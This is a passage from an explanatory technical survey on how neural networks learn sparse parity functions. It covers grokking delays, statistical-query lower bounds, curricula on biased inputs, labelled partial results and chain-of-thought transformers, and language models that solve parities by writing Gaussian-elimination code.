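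Barak and colleagues trained a network of 100 ReLU units with batches of 32. With plenty of examples, accuracy on training and test strings rose together. With very few, the network never generalised. With an intermediate number, test accuracy rose later than training accuracy. Weight decay made a large difference in this range. More of it let the network generalise from smaller training sets, but too much stopped it from learning at all. According to *Grokking Beyond the Euclidean Norm of Model Parameters* (2025), Merrill and colleagues found in 2023 that two parts of the network compete during such runs, a dense one that memorises and a sparse one that computes the parity.

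Test accuracy does not always lag behind training accuracy. *The Norm-Separation Delay Law of Grokking* (2026) reports 15 runs on parities of three bits out of 20, 30 or 40, using AdamW, a variant of Adam with weight decay. Test accuracy passed 95 per cent at the same time as training accuracy. The paper argues that a delay occurs only when training can reach a memorising solution with much larger weights than the generalising one.

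*The Weight Norm Sets the Grokking Timescale* (2026) found delayed generalisation on sparse parities, and the delay depended on the overall size of the weights. Across a fourfold range of learning rates, the network generalised at almost the same weight size, within about 3 per cent, but the time it took to reach that size varied about fourfold. Weight decay determined the size at which it generalised.

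Effective width may also influence whether a network memorises early. Singh and colleagues show that when effective width is far smaller than the number of training examples, a network needs very large output weights to fit every label without first learning S. When effective width is comparable to the number of examples, such large weights may no longer be necessary.

Edelman and colleagues also found that, over part of the range of training set sizes, larger sets led to lower success rates and longer training times, though this effect disappeared in wider networks. Paren found a similar slowdown in transformers on parities that depend on half of the input bits.

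### Can reused examples beat the SQ count?

Training on a fixed set can work with very little data. In *Grokking Can Be Steered* (2026), a network learned a parity of three bits out of 20 from about 300 examples, using all of them at every step. It reached perfect test accuracy in all three runs, with no delay. By the estimate used above for 50 bits, a single ReLU unit would need about 30,000 fresh examples to identify S for 20 bits.

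This doesn't prove that reusing examples was the reason, since having many units can also reduce the number of examples needed. In the theorem of Edelman and colleagues, a network trained on a fixed set needs fewer than n^(k−1) examples whenever k is at least 4, but it trains for only a constant number of steps. It needs fewer examples because it has up to nᵏ units, and it uses at least as many queries as a narrow network.

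Their lower bound also applies to training on a reused set. Its proof follows an imaginary run that ignores the labels, and along that run a fixed sample gives gradients nearly as accurate as fresh samples would. But the proof allows an adversary to add an error as large as the sampling error, whereas real sampling error contains information about S. A second pass could in principle use that information, as networks specially designed to carry out Gaussian elimination on a fixed set do.

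Whether reusing examples helps ordinary networks learn sparse parities seems to be an open question. Reuse is known to help on some targets with Gaussian inputs. *From Information to Generative Exponent* (2025) describes how repeated batches can let a learner succeed with fewer examples than it would need if it used only correlations with the label. The learner does this by using a non-linear function of the label, such as its square. This gain is unavailable for parities, because the square of a +1 or −1 label is always 1, and every function of the label is a constant plus a multiple of it. The paper also notes that the best known guarantees for gradient flow on a full data set, reused throughout training, do not show the improvement even for the Gaussian targets.

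### Shortening the plateau

*Egalitarian Gradient Descent* (Saheb Pasand and Dohmatob, 2025) shortens the delay by modifying the gradient. A layer's gradient is a matrix that can be split into independent directions with different strengths. In ordinary training, a few directions are far stronger than the rest, so the weights move quickly along them and hardly at all along the others. The method keeps the directions but gives them all the same strength.

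They explain the effect with a linear classifier that has one input of variance 1 and one of small variance ε. Gradient descent soon separates the training points, but if the starting weights are large, it takes on the order of 1/ε steps to correct the weight on the low-variance input, and test accuracy is lower until then. When both inputs have the same variance, the number of steps no longer depends on ε.

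They also tested it on parities with two relevant bits out of 400, three out of 100 and four out of 50. Each time, a one-hidden-layer ReLU network trained on batches of 32 generalised much sooner with it than with SGD. The theory covers only the linear classifier, so it does not establish how the speedup on parities grows with n or k.

### Plain networks and transformers with noisy labels

Paren compared plain networks with transformers when 0 to 40 per cent of the labels were wrong. The transformers coped better with wrong labels but worse with long strings. The plain networks often memorised the wrong labels instead of learning the parity. Larger training sets widened both differences.

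One group of runs used sparser parities than the rest, with four relevant bits out of 14 to 20 and 15 per cent of the labels wrong. Both kinds of network learned these parities when given 80,000 or more training examples. When the number of relevant bits was fixed, adding irrelevant bits had less effect than Paren had seen elsewhere, and it mattered mostly when data were scarce.

Theory had suggested a larger advantage for transformers. Han and Ghoshdastidar showed in 2025 that a single attention head can efficiently pick out the relevant positions in a case where a plain network with equivalent parameters cannot. In Paren's experiments, however, the plain networks needed fewer parameters and less computation than the transformers. The comparison is loose because the two also differed in learning rate and weight decay.

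## Which changes to the data, the labels or the architecture make parities easy?

The hardness results apply when the inputs are uniform, the learner receives only the final label, and nothing in its design favours the right set. When researchers change the inputs or add labels, ordinary gradient descent can learn much longer parities. In most of these cases the SQ bound does not apply, because the new task contains a signal that shows up in averages over examples, and an SQ algorithm could learn it too. Gaussian elimination and the emulation network instead avoid the bound on the original task by using individual examples.

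### Inputs that reveal the relevant bits

In *Learning Parities with Neural Networks*, Daniely and Malach (2020) used a different input distribution for each set S of relevant bits. Half of the inputs are drawn uniformly. In the other half, the bits in S are all +1 or all −1, with equal probability, and the remaining bits are uniform. The label is the product of the bits in S, and S has odd size, so in this second half the label equals each bit in S.

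Over the whole distribution, each relevant bit has correlation ½ with the label and each irrelevant bit has correlation 0. An SQ algorithm can therefore find S, the set of relevant bits, with n queries at a tolerance of 0.2. With n = 100 and 400 examples, the sampling error in each estimated correlation is about 0.05, a tenth of a relevant bit's correlation.

Gradient descent uses the same signal. Daniely and Malach trained a network with one hidden layer of ReLU units with outputs capped at 6. At the first step, the uniform strings contribute almost nothing to the gradient. The other strings push all of a unit's weights on the bits in S in the same direction, and weight decay erases the initial weights. A sizable fraction of the units then respond almost only to the number of ones in S, and later steps combine them into the zigzag function of that number that computes the parity. Barak and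 colleagues' proof for uniform inputs is similar, but the signal there shrinks as n grows.

The network's error goes to 0 on the mixture, and uniform strings make up half of it, so the network also learns the parity on uniform strings. However, ignoring constants, the proof's error bound is vacuous unless the network has more than k¹⁶ units and the strings have more than k³⁴ bits, which is about 10¹⁶ bits for k = 3.

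Daniely and Malach also proved that this kind of training can do something that fixed features cannot. A fixed-feature model computes N functions of the string, chosen before it receives any data, and trains only a weighted sum of them. If the features lie between −1 and 1, the list of weights has length at most B, and k is at most n/16, then for some S the hinge loss is at least

½ − √N·B/(√2·2ᵏ).

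Outputting one relevant bit gives a loss of 0 on the revealing strings and an average of 1 on the uniform ones, for an overall loss of ½. With k = 50, a million features and B = 1,000,000, every fixed-feature model has some S for which it improves on ½ by at most a millionth. The proof applies the familiar counting argument to each feature.

### Sparse strings first

Building those distributions requires knowing S. A designer who does not know S can still make ones rare everywhere. Suppose each bit is independently a one with probability p, so that xᵢ averages μ = 1 − 2p. The product χ_S(x)·xᵢ averages μ^(k−1) if i is in S, and μ^(k+1) if it is not. Subtracting the product of the separate averages, μ^(k+1), gives the covariance between the bit and the label:

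μ^(k−1)·(1 − μ²) for a relevant bit, and 0 for an irrelevant one.

When ones are rare, a string often has exactly one of them in S, and the label then shows the effect of that position alone. The table gives rough figures for n = 100 and k = 10. The last column gives the number of examples needed for all ten positions in S to stand out almost every time.

| Share of ones | Covariance of a relevant bit with the label | Examples needed |
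|---|---|---|
| 50% (uniform) | 0 | this method fails |
| 25% | 0.0015 | 20 million |
| 10% | 0.048 | 9,000 |
| 5% | 0.074 | 2,000 |

The SQ bound for uniform inputs does not apply to the biased strings, because two different parities are correlated on them. Their correlation is μᵐ, where m is the number of positions that appear in only one of the two parities.

Training only on sparse strings is not enough, because the network sees almost no examples from most of the zigzag. When 5 per cent of bits are ones, only about one string in a thousand has four or more ones among the ten relevant positions, compared with 83 per cent of uniform strings. *A Mathematical Model for Curriculum Learning for Parities* (Cornacchia and Mossel, 2023) proves that SGD needs far less computation with a *curriculum*, which trains on biased strings first and uniform strings afterwards, than with uniform strings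 alone. It also proves that some curricula with a finite number of stages fail on "Hamming mixtures", functions that follow different parities depending on how many ones the string contains. Cornacchia and Mossel conjecture that a continuously changing curriculum could do better.

The order of training examples can matter even when the pool of strings is fixed. *Provable Advantage of Curriculum Learning on Parity Targets with Mixed Inputs* (Abbe, Cornacchia and Lotfi, 2023) considers pools that mix sparse and dense strings. If 1 per cent of the strings are sparse, training in random order shrinks their signal to about 1 per cent of its size, while the dense strings add sampling error. Detecting the signal then takes about 10,000 times as many examples as it would with sparse strings alone. Picking out the sparse strings first takes only 100 times as many, because one example in 100 is sparse.

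Abbe, Cornacchia and Lotfi proved that, at learning rates of ordinary size, training on sparse strings first can reduce the number of steps needed to learn a parity. In some settings, a two-layer ReLU network trained this way needs fewer steps than any fully connected network trained by noisy gradient descent on the unsorted pool. In their experiments, the curriculum reduced both the number of examples and the number of steps when sparse strings were a small enough share of the pool. The benefit was weaker for a transformer than for plain networks. This gap between two ways of running gradient descent has little to do with SQ hardness, because an SQ algorithm can ignore the dense strings by choosing queries that return 0 on them.

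### Labels for the parts

Extra labels can help even when there is no hidden subset of positions to find. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues built a parity task from images. Each example was a set of k images of 28 by 28 pixels, each showing one straight line. An image counted as +1 if its line sloped upwards and −1 if it sloped downwards. The label was the product of these k signs. One network scored each image, and a second network combined the scores.

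Training both networks only on the final label worked for k = 1 and k = 2 but failed completely for k ≥ 3, even after 20,000 steps. Also training the first network on the sign of each image gave high accuracy within 2,500 steps.

For three images, the label is y₁y₂y₃. While the network cannot yet classify the second and third images, the factor y₂y₃ acts as a nearly random sign, so the label's information about the first image mostly averages out. If the scores start with a small correlation c with the true signs, the useful signal for k images is proportional to c^(k−1). With c = 0.05, this factor is 0.05 for two images and 0.0025 for three.

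Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues proved a related bound for an idealised version with Gaussian images of d pixels, each labelled by which side of a plane it falls on. Relative to the whole gradient, the part that depends on the plane has an average squared size that is at most of order (√(k·log d/d))ᵏ. For k = 3 and d = 784, the base is about 0.16 up to a constant factor, compared with ½ per bit for random parities. They also found that the signal in the real network was extremely weak at the start of training for k ≥ 3. The failure in an earlier experiment of this kind was attributed to local minima, but these measurements suggest that the gradients were uninformative.

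### A running parity with every partial result labelled

The same idea works when the relevant positions are hidden. For S = {1, 3, 4}, let z₁ be the first relevant bit, z₂ the parity of the first two relevant bits, and z₃ the parity of all three, which is the usual label. Each of the four strings from the earlier elimination example now has three labels.

| String | z₁ | z₂ | z₃ |
|---|---|---|---|
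| 1100 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 0110 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1011 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 0011 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

From top to bottom in the table, the values of z₁ are 1, 0, 1, 0, which match only the first bit of the four strings. The values of z₁ + z₂ modulo 2 are 0, 1, 1, 1, which match only the third bit, and those of z₂ + z₃ are 0, 0, 1, 1, which match only the fourth. These three bits make up S, so the learner has found it without solving a system of equations.

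When the training data include the partial results of the parity, each one is the parity of just two bits, the previous partial result and one new input bit. For n = 60 and k = 30, an SQ algorithm can then test all 60 positions at each of the 30 steps with 1,800 queries at a tolerance of 0.4. With only the final label, the lower bound at that tolerance is about 2 × 10¹⁶ queries. This bound does not apply when the partial results are given, because queries can use them to identify one position at a time. About 20 examples are enough, because each example rules out a wrong position with probability one half at each step.

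Kim and Suzuki (2024), in *Transformers Provably Solve Parity Efficiently with Chain of Thought*, proved that a simple transformer can learn parities by computing partial results arranged as a tree. For a parity of k = 8 bits, the network computes the parities of four pairs of bits, combines these into two results, and then combines those into one. Its fixed final layer turns the average of two ±1 bits into their product, so training only has to find which two earlier values to use at each step.

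If a partial result is the parity of two earlier values, the product of all three is 1 on every example. For a wrong pair, the product averages close to 0. At the start, the network gives all earlier values equal weight, and the gradient contains these products for every pair. So a single step with a large learning rate is enough to pick out the right pairs at every point of the tree, using slightly more than n² examples. During this step, training supplies the correct earlier results, which is called *teacher forcing*.

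Kim and Suzuki compared training on partial labels with training on the final label alone, but the gap they proved is small for a feasible number of examples. With on the order of n^(11+ε) examples, their general lower bound, which allows adversarial errors in the gradients, shows only that training on the final label takes at least about n^(ε/4) steps, compared with one step using the partial labels. For n = 64 and ε = 1, that is about three steps with about 10²¹ examples, ignoring constants. The gap becomes exponential only when the number of examples is exponential.

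The difference is clearer in their experiments, where they trained transformers on 100,000 strings of 64 bits, with k up to 32. With only the final label, the network settled on outputs close to 0 and did not learn the parity. With partial labels and teacher forcing, it did. Without teacher forcing, the network had to build on its own earlier results, and for k = 32 its mistakes accumulated until training became unstable. They solved this by adding a filter that ignored later steps until the earlier ones produced results that varied from string to string. The network then learned the tree one level at a time.

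### Removing the steps again

A network trained on partial results normally has to write them out every time it labels a new string. *Learning through Internalization* (Tsilivis, Joshi and colleagues, 2026) removes this need by deleting the partial results in stages during training. A one-layer transformer first trains with all of z₁, …, z_k, then without z₁, then without z₁ and z₂, and so on, until it outputs the final parity directly.

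Each deletion leaves the network a small problem to solve. If it already computes z₄ from the input string and must now compute z₅, its answer is wrong exactly when the fifth relevant bit is a one, so its errors reveal that bit's position. Tsilivis and colleagues proved that, with high probability, the final network is correct on every string. The proof uses batches of order n³ examples, up to logarithmic factors, and about n steps for each of the k stages. Like Kim and Suzuki's proof, it keeps the layer that computes parity fixed. It also rounds the weights to whole numbers after each stage, although the experiments by Tsilivis and colleagues worked without rounding.

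A plain ReLU network also learned to predict parities of 25-bit strings with k = 12 when 10 per cent of the final labels were wrong. It received the partial results as 11 additional inputs, which training gradually replaced with zeros. By the end, it could predict the parity from the 25 bits alone, while a network that never received the partial results failed. Training on a random mixture of all the stages also worked. The partial results contained no errors, so this does not show a way to learn parities when every label is noisy.

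Tsilivis and colleagues trained transformers to track running sums modulo small numbers, including modulo 2, in a task where the networks also had to learn the addition rule. Networks that had learned to skip steps often did well on strings like those in training but worse on strings with a different mix of symbols. Networks that wrote out every step lost little or no accuracy.

### Revealing part of a solution

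A learner without labels for every step can still benefit from testing its own answers. *RL for Reasoning by Adaptively Revealing Rationales* uses a task in which the model receives 16 random bits X₁, …, X₁₆ and writes 16 pairs (Yᵢ, Zᵢ). It can choose each Yᵢ freely, but Zᵢ must equal Zᵢ₋₁ + Yᵢ + Xᵢ modulo 2, starting from Z₀ = 0, so each Zᵢ is a parity of three bits. The model gets the full reward only if every pair is right, which happens by chance once in 65,536 attempts on average.

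The method starts by revealing all the pairs except the last, so the model succeeds about half the time by guessing. Over several attempts at the same string, it tries both values of Y₁₆, and the correct Z₁₆ differs between them. Since nothing else changes, the model can learn from the rewards that Z₁₆ depends on Y₁₆. This leaves a parity of two unknown bits instead of three. Once the model has learned the last pair, training hides the pair before it, and so on.

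The reduction matters because a three-bit parity needs on the order of n² examples and a two-bit parity only about n. Z₁₆ could depend on any of 47 earlier symbols, so n is 47 and n² is 2,209. The training set of 1,024 examples falls between them. This comparison is rough because it ignores constants, but the experimental results are consistent with it. Llama 3.2 1B, a small language model, learned the task in under 700 iterations. Supervised training followed by ordinary reinforcement learning never got beyond the small reward for correctly formatted answers.

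The SQ bound does not apply because the model gets feedback on strings that it partly chooses, whereas Kearns's oracle only returns averages over random strings.

### One XOR step used many times

A recurrent network applies the same weights at every position, so to compute the full parity it only needs to learn one rule, which combines the stored parity with the next bit and has four cases. A fully connected network has to find a suitable weight for every position separately.

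Even so, the final label may give very little information about the rule. Suppose a half-trained network updates its stored bit correctly with probability (1 + c)/2, independently at each position. After t positions, the stored bit has a correlation of cᵗ with the true parity, which rises with c at a rate of t·c^(t−1). With c = ½, that rate is about 10⁻¹³ for strings of 50 bits. If the lengths vary evenly from 1 to 50, the average rate is about 0.08, almost all of it from the short strings. This may be why, in OpenAI's experiment, a recurrent network failed on strings of 50 bits but succeeded when the lengths varied. Supplying the partial results during training also makes parities easy. Kim and Suzuki describe a 2023 proof by Wies and colleagues that a simple recurrent network then learns them in polynomially many steps.

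The SQ bound does not apply to the full parity, because that is a single known target. For a random parity, changing the architecture alone cannot help gradient descent on noisy population gradients, because Abbe and Sandon's bound covers every network of polynomial size. For example, Kim and Suzuki's transformer had the two-bit rule built in and could apply it as often as needed, but it still failed when trained on only the final label.

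Structure helps when it reduces the number of candidate sets. Abbe and colleagues mention earlier work that used parities to show an advantage of convolutional networks, which apply the same small unit to every stretch of the input. If the ten relevant positions out of 100 are known to be consecutive, there are only 91 candidates instead of 1.7 × 10¹³. The SQ bound still holds, but it is too small to matter. A fully connected network with independent random weights cannot benefit, because it treats consecutive positions like any others.

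### Solving one instance without training

A language model can also find a parity without changing its weights. Singhal and colleagues gave models 100 labelled strings and asked for a short Python function that fit the labels. They allowed each model up to five attempts and used another 100 labelled strings to choose which function to keep. One task was the parity of ten hidden positions in strings of 100 bits.

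| Method | Labelled examples | Accuracy on new strings |
|---|---|---|
| Transformer with 75 million weights, trained from scratch | 100,000 | 50.7% |
| GPT-5 Thinking, writing a function without tools | 200 | 50.4% |
| GPT-5 Thinking, labelling new strings directly, with tools | 200 | 79% |
| GPT-5 Thinking, writing a function with tools | 200 | 100% |

Gemini 3.1 Pro also reached 100 per cent when it wrote functions with tools that let it run code while it searched. Without such tools, GPT-5 Thinking still found the full parity, a familiar rule that a model can guess, but it did no better than chance when the parity depended on three or ten hidden positions.

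Each attempt was limited to 20 minutes, too short to test all 1.7 × 10¹³ sets one by one at a billion per second, so the model's code must have used a shortcut. Gaussian elimination is the obvious one. With 100 equations in 100 unknowns, it leaves about two solutions on average, and usually only the true solution would have so few ones.

The language model solved the problem by writing and running a program, which evades the SQ bound, as Gaussian elimination does. This does not show that gradient descent can learn the parity, because SGD trained the model before anyone chose the hidden positions.
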